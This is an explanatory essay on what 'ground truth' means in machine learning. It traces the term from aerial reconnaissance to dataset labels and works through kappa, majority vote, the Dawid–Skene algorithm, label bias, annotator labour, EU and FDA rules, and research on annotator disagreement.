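# Ground truth and objectivity in machine learning: what the assumption does, and where it fails

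## What is ground truth in machine learning?

In machine learning, ground truth means the values that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Systems that sort, score or predict things, such as spam filters and programs that read medical scans, usually learn by imitating these values, and developers then judge the systems by comparing their output with ground truth. Some of these values are firmly established, as the term suggests. Others come from a program that picks words out of doctors' reports, or from a majority vote among paid crowd workers.

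### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts chest scans into "disease" and "no disease". The usual method is supervised learning. Developers collect several thousand scans (the items) and attach an answer to each (the label). They set some scans aside as a test set and give the rest, the training set, to a learning algorithm. The algorithm starts with a model whose outputs are more or less arbitrary, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. After many rounds, the developers run the finished model on the test set. If its output matches the label on 930 of 1,000 test scans, the model's accuracy is 93%.

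No one examines a patient at any point in this procedure. If a scan of healthy lungs is labelled "disease" in the training set, the model is trained towards the wrong answer. If the scan is in the test set, a correct answer is counted as an error. *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (Jaton, 2021) describes labelled datasets as the outside reference that determines both what a model should learn and how well it has done. In the four award-winning papers Jaton examined, even the designers of "unsupervised" algorithms, which look for patterns without labels, needed labelled datasets to show that their results were good.

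ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines ground truth as the "value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data". A note adds that the term does not imply a consistent match with the real world, so a wrong label is still ground truth under this definition.

MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, got its labels from a program that searches radiologists' written reports for mentions of 14 common findings. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces one of those reports. A patient with lymphoma had a fever, and the doctor wanted to know whether it was pneumonia. The radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the program labelled the scan as pneumonia.

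Radiology reports and images can also disagree before any program is involved. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), one group of expert radiologists labelled 1,000 chest X-ray studies from the images, and another group labelled them from the reports alone. The two sets of labels disagreed on whether anything was abnormal in 43% of the studies. In 239 studies only the image was labelled abnormal, and in 194 only the report was. The researchers had mostly chosen studies whose reports mentioned a finding, so the figure would not carry over to routine clinical practice, but it is far too large to be explained by typing errors.

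### From the ground to the dataset

The "ground" in "ground truth" once meant the literal ground. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, found the phrase in an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth, and then in American intelligence papers on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964. A footnote in one of those papers explains the term as finding out "the actual state of terrestrial surface environment" to support sensors in the air. For example, if an analyst sees a tank in an aerial image, someone at the site can check whether it is there. Civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, was using the phrase by 1965, and NASA devoted a meeting to the subject, the *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967).

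The check was useful because it did not depend on the image. *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, a paper on data from the Landsat satellites, states that the key factor in any test of accuracy is that the method of establishing the ground truth must be independent of the remote-sensing data.

Doubts about the word "truth" came early. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, told a United Nations panel that the term had fallen into disfavour. He said that "ground truth" was sometimes false because field workers made mistakes, and that so many variables were involved that one could wonder what the truth of a situation was. He preferred the term "surface observations", but it did not catch on.

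By the late 1970s, researchers were using the same field visits to train computers. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach* (Joyce, 1978) describes how NASA mapped land cover in Mississippi. Field agents visited about six sites a day, each about 16 hectares with uniform cover, such as a single soybean field. Each site covered about 30 of the satellite's data cells. The computer used these cells to build a statistical profile of each category, such as "soybean field", and then assigned every other cell in the region to the category whose profile fitted best. Joyce put "train" and "recognize" in quotation marks, but the method is essentially supervised learning.

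Machine learning later dropped the field visit. Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020) observe in *Ground truth to fake geographies* that in machine learning the term covers the expected outputs "obtained by any means". With the chest scans, a radiologist writes the report largely by looking at the same image that the model will later receive, so the label is a second reading of the image and not an independent check on it. This looser usage is now much more common. Woodhouse counted about 6,088 remote-sensing articles with the phrase in the title, abstract or keywords, against 22,302 in computer science and engineering. He would like everyone to stop using the phrase except for clear-cut categories, such as whether a field is wheat, which someone standing at the gate can check.

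### Where the answers come from

The sources of ground truth differ even within one specialty. In *Ground truth*, an entry in an online radiology reference, Moore and Toumpanakis note that labels for medical images sometimes rest on pathology or laboratory results and sometimes on the opinion of experienced radiologists. Across machine learning, most ground truth comes from one of five sources.

**Instrument readings**, which seem the safest ground truth, can be less accurate for some purposes than the estimates they are used to correct. Weather stations on the Greenland ice, for example, measure how much sunlight the surface reflects, and scientists have used them to correct satellite estimates. But each station sees a patch at most 21 metres across, while the satellite's pixel is 463 metres wide. Woodhouse describes a study that surveyed the area in between by drone and found that the stations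 overestimated the wider area's reflectivity by up to 10%. The instruments were working well, but a climate model needs the reflectivity of the wider area, which the satellite estimated more accurately.

**Expert judgement** is the standard source of ground truth in medicine. In *Multi-Stage Cascaded Deep Learning-Based Model for Acute Aortic Syndrome Detection*, three board-certified radiologists independently reviewed each chest CT scan for damage to the wall of the aorta, and the researchers used the majority view as the ground truth.

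**Crowd judgement** works when labelling requires only ordinary knowledge. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that people construct every ground truth, and they cite ImageNet as an example. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that drove much of the progress in image recognition. About 49,000 paid workers from 167 countries checked whether a given thing appeared in a picture, and the collection kept the pictures on which enough of them agreed.

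**Recorded outcomes** don't need an annotator (a person or model that assigns labels). *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score* compared the X-ray scores of hospital patients with COVID-19 against whether they later died. Few people would dispute that a patient died, but the death is less certain evidence of the state of the lungs on the day of the X-ray, since age and treatment also affect survival.

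**Synthetic data and automatic tests** have known answers by design. Högberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted artificial nodules into real lung images and compared how well people and neural networks found them. The researchers knew where every nodule was because they had put it there, but real tumours may look different. Tests for computer code work similarly. A program that sorts names can be checked against lists whose correct order is known, but it may pass and still fail on a list that nobody thought to include.

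### Three meanings of "objective"

People often call ground truth objective, but the word has at least three meanings. It can mean that a fact exists whatever anyone thinks about it, that a procedure gives the same result whoever applies it, or that a result is free of bias. In practice, something can be objective in one of these senses but not in another.

Repeatable procedures are the easiest of these to arrange, and they are easily mistaken for the others. Under the rule in Joyce's manual, a forest counts as pine forest if pines make up at least 75% of the crown area in the upper canopy. Two careful surveyors using this rule should classify any stand of trees the same way. The trees exist regardless of the surveyors, but people chose the 75% threshold rather than finding it in nature. If they had chosen 70%, a stand with 72% pine would count as pine forest.

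Repeatability doesn't prevent bias either. The labelling program will return "pneumonia" for the lymphoma patient's report every time it is run, which is more consistent than any human labeller. There is also a correct answer here, since the patient either had pneumonia that day or did not. But Rafferty and Rajan report that programs of this type are unreliable on negations, so they tend to give false positives for patients whose radiologists explicitly ruled a disease out.

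### Construct, proxy, reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for these problems, which Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought into computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is the thing one wants to know, such as health need or the severity of an illness. It may not be directly observable, and it often starts out vague (*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, 2025). Even a physical construct, such as canopy height, can be vague. Woodhouse lists seven definitions of it, including the average height of all trees and the average height of the 100 tallest trees per hectare, and the results for a single stand can differ by several metres.

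Developers can rarely record a construct directly, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that takes its place. Health spending can be a proxy for health need. In MIMIC-CXR, the word "pneumonia" in a report is a proxy for pneumonia in a lung.

Labels can be assessed for reliability and validity. A label is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, for instance when the same radiologist rereads a scan a month later or a colleague reads it. It is valid if the measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. Random label error, such as a tired annotator's slips that are unrelated to what is in the scan, lowers reliability and tends to cancel out over many items. Systematic label error is skewed in one direction for some kinds of items or people, so it does not cancel out, and repeating the measurement will not expose it because the same mistake recurs.

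Validity is harder to test than reliability, and it is a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists the checks that Jacobs and Wallach proposed: whether the measurements look plausible, cover every relevant aspect of the construct, correlate with other measurements of it, and predict what they ought to predict. The COVID-19 severity score does reasonably well on prediction, since higher scores on early X-rays were associated with more deaths. Its reliability was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 among three radiologists who independently scored the same 85 X-rays.

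### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

Kappa is the usual statistic for agreement between annotators. Raw agreement, the share of items they label the same way, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. For example, two readers might each flag 10 of the same 100 scans as diseased, with only 5 flagged by both. Their raw agreement is still 90%, mostly because neither reader flagged 85 of the scans.

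| | Reader B flags | Reader B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reader A clears | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 scans, or 90%, which sounds excellent. But suppose each reader had flagged 10 scans at random. Both would flag a given scan with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would clear it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the readers actually filled:

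kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Reader B cleared every scan, raw agreement with Reader A would still be 90%, but kappa would fall to 0.

The same raw agreement can also go with a much higher kappa. In *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, a tuberculosis-detecting program read digital X-rays and then smartphone photographs of the same films. Its two readings matched in 90.5% of pairs, nearly the same rate as in the worked case, but kappa was 0.81. Chance agreement was therefore only about 50%, as happens when positive and negative results are roughly equally common. On the scale in *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary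 Hospitals*, a study of lung-cancer screening, 0.44 counts as "moderate" and 0.81 as "almost perfect". These cut-offs are conventions, like the 75% cut-off for pine.

Moore and Toumpanakis advise developers to find out "how true" their ground truth is by measuring how much readers differ from one another and from themselves. This is good advice for assessing reliability. The three radiologists who labelled the aorta scans reached a kappa of 0.92, which makes it unlikely that their labels were careless or arbitrary. But their agreement cannot rule out a mistake that all three would make, and we cannot tell from the table in the worked case whether the five scans that both readers flagged show any disease.

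## How is the assumption built into systems that are scaled up?

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that moves urgent chest X-rays to the top of the radiologist's queue. Its developers may know that a label is not the same as the truth. But a hospital that buys the program sees little more than an accuracy figure, and by then the decisions behind that figure are hard to find.

### From an aim to an accuracy figure

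The company first has to choose a target. The construct it wants to measure is urgency, but no archive records that, so it chooses pneumonia, which radiologists do record. The choice is reasonable, although it leaves out patients with a collapsed lung, who may need a doctor sooner. From then on, the developers work on "detecting pneumonia" and no longer consider urgency.

Next, the company writes the label set and the instructions. It offers two labels, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and tells annotators to pick the first when in doubt. A doubtful scan therefore gets the same label as a clear case of pneumonia. Högberg and colleagues describe a similar rule in a widely used dataset of mushrooms. Its labels came from a field guide, and mushrooms of unknown edibility were put in the "poisonous" class. This rule is sensible for anyone who plans to eat the mushrooms, but the dataset does not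 show which ones were unknown, and researchers have used its two labels as ground truth ever since.

The company then hires three radiologists. Experts sometimes start without a finished set of labels. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), a study of labelling teams with expert members, found that some teams designed their labels according to set principles, some revised them in rounds, and some improvised. If the company's radiologists decide in the second week that a faint shadow behind the heart counts as pneumonia, the first week's labels follow a different rule from the rest unless someone redoes them.

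Each scan now has three labels, but the usual training method uses only one. The company keeps the majority label and discards the other votes, so a scan that split the radiologists two to one is recorded the same way as one on which they all agreed. The training algorithm then corrects the model just as strongly on both scans.

Finally, the developers test the model on scans set aside from the same collection. It matches the label on 93% of them, and the brochure says that the program "detects pneumonia with 93% accuracy". A more exact claim would be that it matches the majority of three radiologists, who were told to flag doubtful cases, on 93% of X-rays from one archive.

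### Errors that the training and test sets share

The test has a weakness that running it more carefully won't fix. Suppose a harmless shadow looks like an infection, and the radiologists wrongly label 100 of the 1,000 test scans "pneumonia" because of it. They made the same mistake in the training set, so the model has learned it. The model matches 930 of the test labels and scores 93%, but 100 of those labels are wrong, so it is right about only 830 patients. A flawless model would disagree with all 100 wrong labels and score 90%, so the company would pick the worse model if it compared the two on this test.

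A model cannot predict an annotator's random errors, so its answers don't match those labels and its score falls. These errors tend to cancel out, yet they lower the score, while the systematic errors that the model has copied do not. To find the systematic errors, the company needs evidence from another source, such as laboratory results or the patient's later history, just as analysts of aerial images needed someone on the ground.

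In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced systematic errors into seven datasets by changing positive labels to negative for members of a disadvantaged group. They changed labels only in the data used to develop the models, not in the test data. In one dataset, a public collection of chest X-rays, the disadvantaged group was women. With the original labels, the rates at which the model detected disease in sick men and sick women differed by 1 percentage point.

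| Share of women's positive labels changed to negative | Gap in detection rate between men and women |
|---|---|
| None | 1 point |
| 20% | 9 points |
| 80% | 40 points |
| All | 48 points |

The harm varied between datasets. In a set of employment records, the gap between ethnic groups grew only from 5 to 9 points even when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was wrong, and the increase was not statistically significant. Ceccon and colleagues found that the harm was greatest where a model could easily tell the groups apart, as it can almost perfectly with men's and women's chest X-rays.

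The gap was visible only because the researchers had left the test labels unchanged. If they had changed those too, many of the model's failures to detect illness in women would have counted as correct answers. They point out that even their test set was "unbiased" only in a narrow sense, since it contained whatever errors the original dataset had.

### Majority vote

Majority vote is the simplest way to turn several labels into one. The company collects an odd number of labels for each scan, counts them, keeps the more common label and discards the count.

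This can improve accuracy a good deal. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least two of them are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is right about 90% of the time, although no member is better than 80%. But if all three readers make the same mistakes on the same scans, the panel is right only 80% of the time, and the company has paid for two extra readers who add no accuracy. The method also gives a careful specialist's vote the same weight as a hurried trainee's.

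When a company collects labels by majority vote, it assumes a ground truth if it stores the winning label as the correct answer. The vote itself does not require that assumption, since one can find the majority's favourite flavour of ice cream without supposing that everyone else is mistaken. On a matter of taste or values, storing only the winning label removes the minority's answers from the data as if they were errors.

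### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Two statisticians, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, published a more refined method in 1979 for medical records, in which several clinicians may give conflicting answers about the same patient. Their algorithm estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the better ones. It does this without an answer key, which sounds circular, since one needs the right answers to judge the annotators and good annotators to find the right answers. The algorithm gets round this by alternating between the two:

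1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Take the guesses as correct and work out each annotator's error rates, such as how often Reader B misses pneumonia and how often Reader B sees it where there is none. Work out how common each true label is, too.
3. Use these rates to calculate, for each item, the probability of each possible true label.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the numbers settle.

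Suppose the three radiologists label 100 scans as follows.

| Number of scans | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | flags | flags | flags | pneumonia |
| 7 | flags | flags | clears | pneumonia |
| 7 | flags | clears | flags | pneumonia |
| 1 | clears | flags | flags | pneumonia |
| 40 | clears | clears | clears | clear |
| 7 | clears | flags | clears | clear |
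| 7 | clears | clears | flags | clear |
| 1 | flags | clears | clears | clear |

The majority labels 45 scans as pneumonia and 55 as clear. Measured against these labels, Reader A misses 1 of the 45 and wrongly flags 1 of the 55. Readers B and C each miss 7 of the 45 and wrongly flag 7 of the 55.

Now take the scan in the last row, which only Reader A flagged. If the patient has pneumonia, then A was right and both B and C missed it. If the patient does not, then A raised a false alarm and B and C were right. The algorithm multiplies the share of scans in each class by the probability of those three readings:

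pneumonia: 0.45 × 44/45 × 7/45 × 7/45 ≈ 0.0106

no pneumonia: 0.55 × 1/55 × 48/55 × 48/55 ≈ 0.0076

The probability of pneumonia is 0.0106 / (0.0106 + 0.0076), or about 58%, so after one round Reader A has outvoted the other two. The second round raises the probability to about 71%, and further rounds raise it more, because each round also lowers Reader A's estimated error rate.

Reader A's extra weight comes entirely from agreement with the other readers on other scans. This is good evidence of skill if the readers make their mistakes independently. But if B and C trained at the same hospital and learned the same bad habit there, the algorithm could count their shared mistakes as correct and give Reader A less weight for correctly disagreeing. The algorithm also assumes that a reader's error rates are the same for every scan in a class, but some cases of pneumonia are much easier to see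 than others.

Majority vote can be used without assuming a hidden truth, but the Dawid–Skene formula includes one, because it treats every item as belonging to exactly one true class, which annotators report with errors. The algorithm will produce a probability for any set of labels, including labels for whether jokes are offensive. A result of 58% for a joke would mean a 58% chance that "offensive" is the one right answer, not that 58% of people take offence. The developer of a joke filter would probably want to know the share of people who take offence.

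### Why large projects need one right answer

The assumption persists partly because it makes large projects affordable. If every item has one right answer, it does not matter who labels it. ImageNet's 49,000 workers could divide up the photographs because, in principle, any of them would give the same answer about a given photograph. A company can also replace workers who leave and check the new workers' labels against existing ones.

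Stored answers also let developers test a model with little time or effort. A computer can compare a model's output with 1,000 labels in moments, while three radiologists might need days to judge the same output. Developers try many versions of a model before they release one, and convening a panel for each version would be impractical.

Finally, other people can reuse the labels, often for purposes that the people who made them never had in mind. Högberg and colleagues cite Adult, a dataset first collected to demonstrate a data visualization program. It has since become a standard test for machine learning, and Ceccon and colleagues used it as one of their seven datasets.

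Reusing a dataset can preserve old decisions even when every label is correct. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains images of 28 × 28 pixels because computers in the 1990s could not easily handle the original 128 × 128. A seven is still a seven at the smaller size, but thousands of programs trained on MNIST cannot read the full-size originals. Other decisions mislead later users. Högberg and colleagues cite a public set of MRI scans that undocumented processing had made easier to work with than real ones. A model's performance fell by 47% when researchers moved it from this set to newly collected scans.

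### Who labels, and under what pressure

Critics of data labelling object most to the idea that annotators are interchangeable. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the subject from seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search cut 30,897 papers to 3,043, reading titles and abstracts left 489, and reading the full texts left 346, which three researchers then sorted by theme. The review itself used a majority vote at the title stage, which is a sensible way to make a reading list. A paper went through if two of the three reviewers wanted it, and the team discussed disagreements.

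The review reports that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, so the mix of annotators affects the labels. Labelling platforms narrow that mix, since most of their tasks need a desktop computer and about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. Researchers narrow it again when they clean the data. According to one study in the review, 42% of experiments dropped small demographic categories at that stage.

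In their review, Munir and colleagues describe workers in poorer countries who risk losing their pay if the client rejects their labels. Under this pressure to conform, the workers learn to guess the answer the client wants and keep their own view to themselves. Munir and colleagues also note that volunteers often label specialized data more accurately than paid workers do. They attribute this to motivation, but the reason may be that volunteers know more about the subject.

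In *Whose Truth?*, Miceli (2022) reports seeing similar pressures during fieldwork at two outsourcing firms, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. Narrow instructions, insecure jobs and economic crises in both countries kept the workers obedient, and they labeled data according to the paying client's idea of what was correct.

If a platform withholds pay from annotators who disagree with the rest, kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, will rise whether or not the labels get any better. People also agree when the answer is plain, as with a photograph of a dog, so Munir and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that high agreement requires someone to remove dissenting annotators or labels. Still, a buyer who sees a high kappa should ask how the annotators were paid.

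Of the 346 papers in the review, 252 (72.8%) focused on rich Western countries and 35 (10.1%) on the Global South, but these figures don't show where the annotators live. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Discipline and Label* that most annotators work in the Global South, though they add that reliable estimates are scarce because companies keep the statistics private. They argue that Western categories reach these workers through the task instructions, and that the workers seldom have a way to question those categories. For instance, a worker in Kenya may have to use definitions written in California to decide whether a comment would offend an American.

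The review is good evidence that these pressures exist, but it does not measure how common they are in ordinary datasets. Most of the final papers came from conferences on ethics and on how people use computers, where authors are more likely to study labour conditions. The two conferences in the review that focus on machine learning and language technology supplied about 70% of the initial papers but only 16% of the final ones, partly because the reviewers filtered one of them more strictly.

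### Is every ground truth a construction?

Högberg and colleagues conclude that no ground truth is a neutral record of nature. To make one, people have to decide what to measure, with which instruments, in which categories and on whose word, and other decisions would have produced a different ground truth. This would be true even if annotators were well paid and had no reason to conform. They also conclude that a model's reliability is "situated", meaning that it holds only in a particular context.

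One of Högberg and colleagues' main examples is a model that researchers trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, which reached 74% accuracy. The researchers then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues argue that no one can say which ground truth is "right" without knowing what it is for. People choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which distinctions matter and how much error they can accept.

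A critic could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because choosing a scale does not make a measurement untrue. If one map of Mars labels a patch "rippled sand" and a less detailed map labels it "sand", both labels may be correct.

The jump in accuracy fits this reply. When several fine categories merge into one broad class, confusing them with each other no longer counts as an error. Even random guessing becomes more accurate, rising from about 7% with 14 equally common classes to 20% with 5. The second model scored higher at least partly because its task was easier, and neither score measures whether the labels were true.

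Högberg and colleagues answer several objections, but not this one. They respond to the view that datasets simply represent natural facts by saying that different choices would have led to a different ground truth. This is correct, but two ground truths can differ without contradicting each other, as the two maps of Mars do. They also reject the view of experts as oracles or neutral sensors, because medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. This disagreement shows that experts are fallible or that some cases are ambiguous, but not that there is no fact for them to be wrong about. They add that more data would not remove the need for choices, and that documenting the choices is worth the extra work.

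Another Martian example in the same paper is harder for the critic to deal with. Researchers cataloguing "fresh" impact craters counted a crater as fresh only if they had images of the spot from before and after the impact. They would therefore label a recent crater "not fresh" if they had no earlier image of the spot. That label is correct under the catalogue's definition but false in the ordinary sense of the word. A developer who downloads the labels without the definition could train a model on false statements that the cataloguers never meant to make. The mushroom labels have the same problem, since some mushrooms labelled "poisonous" may be edible.

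There can still be an objective truth about what falls into a category that people chose. The examples support only the narrower claim that judging whether a label is true requires knowing the rule behind it, and datasets often circulate without their rules. This is enough to justify the paper's practical advice to record the choices, build more than one ground truth for the same problem and compare the results. A mission planner told only that a terrain model was "92% accurate" would not know that it had lumped together types of ground that a rover needs to tell apart.

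### What regulators ask of labels

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this advice law for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must use suitable practices for preparing data, including labelling and aggregation, and must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The X-ray company would have to state that it uses pneumonia as a proxy for urgency.

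The article also requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A recital, or explanatory note, on artificialintelligenceact.eu specifies that this includes the labels. The European Commission's short introductory summary of the article, which it marks as not legally binding, leaves out "to the best extent possible" and states that datasets must be "free of errors". MIMIC-CXR, for example, would not meet that standard.

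Article 10 requires developers to look for biases and for gaps in the data, but it does not specify how they should decide what counts as an error, and it does not require test labels from an independent source. If the company's three radiologists share a blind spot, the company could follow the article conscientiously and still miss it.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then does not have to meet the new rules until its design changes significantly. The amendment also lets the Commission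 limit Article 10 for products where other EU law gives equal protection, so the X-ray company cannot yet be sure how much of that article will apply.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, prefers the term "reference standard" to "ground truth". Its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests defines this as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The method may combine several kinds of evidence, including what happens to the patient later. A company that compares its test with a reference standard can report sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). If the company uses a lesser comparison, such as another imperfect test, the FDA recommends reporting only the percentage of agreement, because a mismatch does not show which of the two was wrong.

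"Best available" is a relative standard, so a panel of radiologists may meet it where nothing better exists. The FDA made more detailed recommendations for AI in a 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers the documents a company should submit before it sells a device. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and Blue Goat Cyber, a security firm for device makers, still described it as a draft in 2026.

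## When annotators disagree, is one of them wrong?

The FDA warns that when two imperfect tests disagree, the mismatch does not show which was wrong. This assumes that at least one of them was. The assumption is safe for pneumonia, since the patient either has it or does not. It is less safe when the question is whether a comment like "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. If two annotators disagree, one may have misread the comment, or both may have read it equally carefully but have different standards. A dataset with one label per comment can record only one of their answers.

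### One truth or several

On the traditional view, every item has one correct label, so two annotators who give different labels cannot both be right. This view has often worked well. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recalls a livestock competition in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The individual errors largely cancelled out, and anyone could check the result by weighing the ox. But if you think a message expresses gratitude and two other people choose "approval", no similar measurement can show who is right.

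In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) rejected the idea of a single truth after asking annotators to read medical sentences and name the relation between two highlighted terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, a kind of drug, to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators answered that the drug causes the disease, and others that the disease is a side effect of the drug. Both answers fit the sentence, and most experts could not choose between them.

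The disagreement also reflected how clearly a sentence expressed a relation. Every annotator agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses the relation "treats". They disagreed about a sentence describing how, when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer from this sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence does not state it.

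Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which goes well beyond their evidence. Their annotators disagreed about what a sentence conveys, but whether antibiotics cure typhus does not depend on how anyone reads a sentence about it.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) makes the more modest and more defensible claim that only some differences between annotators are mistakes, such as those caused by a lapse in attention. Plank calls the others human label variation, which can arise because an item is ambiguous or because several answers are correct. Plank accepts a single truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", but not for "Is this comment toxic?"

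Agreement is an imperfect guide to which kind of question annotators are answering, though. Rome would still be the capital of Italy if most annotators thought it was Milan, and doctors often disagree about diagnoses that have a definite answer. It is safer to look at the question itself. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four pictures of pets. Annotators will normally agree on whether each picture shows a cat or a dog, but they are much less likely to agree on whether the animal is calm, neutral or playful.

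### What goes into a label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical way to study the question. They start from a model that survey researchers use. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in another, so each answer is the true value plus an error. With labels, the true value belongs to the item and not to the person answering. Chew and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

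observed label = item's true value + item difficulty + annotator tendency + momentary noise

In their example, annotators judge claims as true, false or unverifiable. Item difficulty affects everyone, as when two annotators both mark a false claim about coffee curing depression as "unverifiable". Annotator tendency affects one person's labels across items, as when someone without medical knowledge keeps getting health claims wrong. Momentary noise covers lapses, such as a tired annotator marking "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as false after getting it right the day before.

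For labels such as "true", which are not numbers, the sum describes how inclined an annotator is to give the correct label, and a standard formula turns this into a probability. Each part of the sum multiplies the odds of a correct answer. Suppose an annotator gets a typical claim right with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If a difficult claim cuts those odds to a third, they become 3 to 1, or 75%. If the annotator is also tired, and this cuts the odds to a third again, they fall to 1 to 1, or 50%.

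Separating the causes of disagreement is useful because they call for different remedies. Clearer instructions can help with difficult items, screening and training can help with annotator tendencies, and shorter sessions can help with lapses. The Dawid–Skene algorithm cannot separate these causes, so a batch of hard scans can make good readers look unskilled.

So far, everyone is aiming at the same truth. Chew and colleagues also give a version in which each annotator has their own:

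annotator's true value for an item = shared value + personal difference

The three kinds of error then apply to this personal value. If two annotators label "You're being ridiculous" differently, and each gives the same label when asked again and stands by it on review, neither has made an error. But an annotator who considers sarcasm offensive and misses it in "Whatever you say, boss" is wrong by their own standard.

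### Testing the two versions on VariErr

One round of labels is not enough to tell a personal standard from a mistake. Chew and colleagues therefore used VariErr (short for "variation versus error"), a dataset whose annotators went back over their own work. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of statements. The annotators decided whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each reason made sense. They judged their own reasons as well as the others', and saw no names on any of them.

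In one pair, the first statement is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither", since the first statement gives no maximum. One answered "follows", but all four later rejected the reason given, including its author. The fourth answered "contradicts", reasoning that 5 or 6 cents is not $5. That annotator later rejected this reason, but two of the others accepted it. The reason is mistaken by strict logic, because a low minimum does not rule out a high maximum, so an answer can be wrong even when annotators accept the reason for it on reflection.

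Chew and colleagues estimated how much the chance of approval depends on the item, the person judging, the person who gave the label, and the pairing of those two people. If there is one shared truth, items should account for most of the variation, because everyone will struggle with the same ones. If truths are individual, differences between people and pairings should account for most of it, because like-minded annotators will keep approving each other's reasons.

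The typical chance of approval was about 90%. The ranges in the table were calculated from the published estimates and give the chance for a source one standard deviation below or above the typical case.

| Source of variation | Variance | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Person judging | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Person who gave the label | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |
| Pairing of the two | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |

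Chew and colleagues also compared two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more across items than across annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30), and the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. When they counted only labels whose reasons the annotator later rejected, errors hardly varied across items (0.05) but varied a great deal across annotators (1.19). Under this definition, ambiguity lowered the odds of an error by about a third, meaning that annotators were more likely to stand by their labels on ambiguous items.

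Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a shared one, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. By their own rule, variation between labellers and between pairings should far exceed variation between items, yet the items vary four times as much as the pairings. The largest variation is between judges, but some judges may simply be stricter about what "makes sense". The pairings also include people judging their own reasons, so a preference for one's own work would look like agreement between two people.

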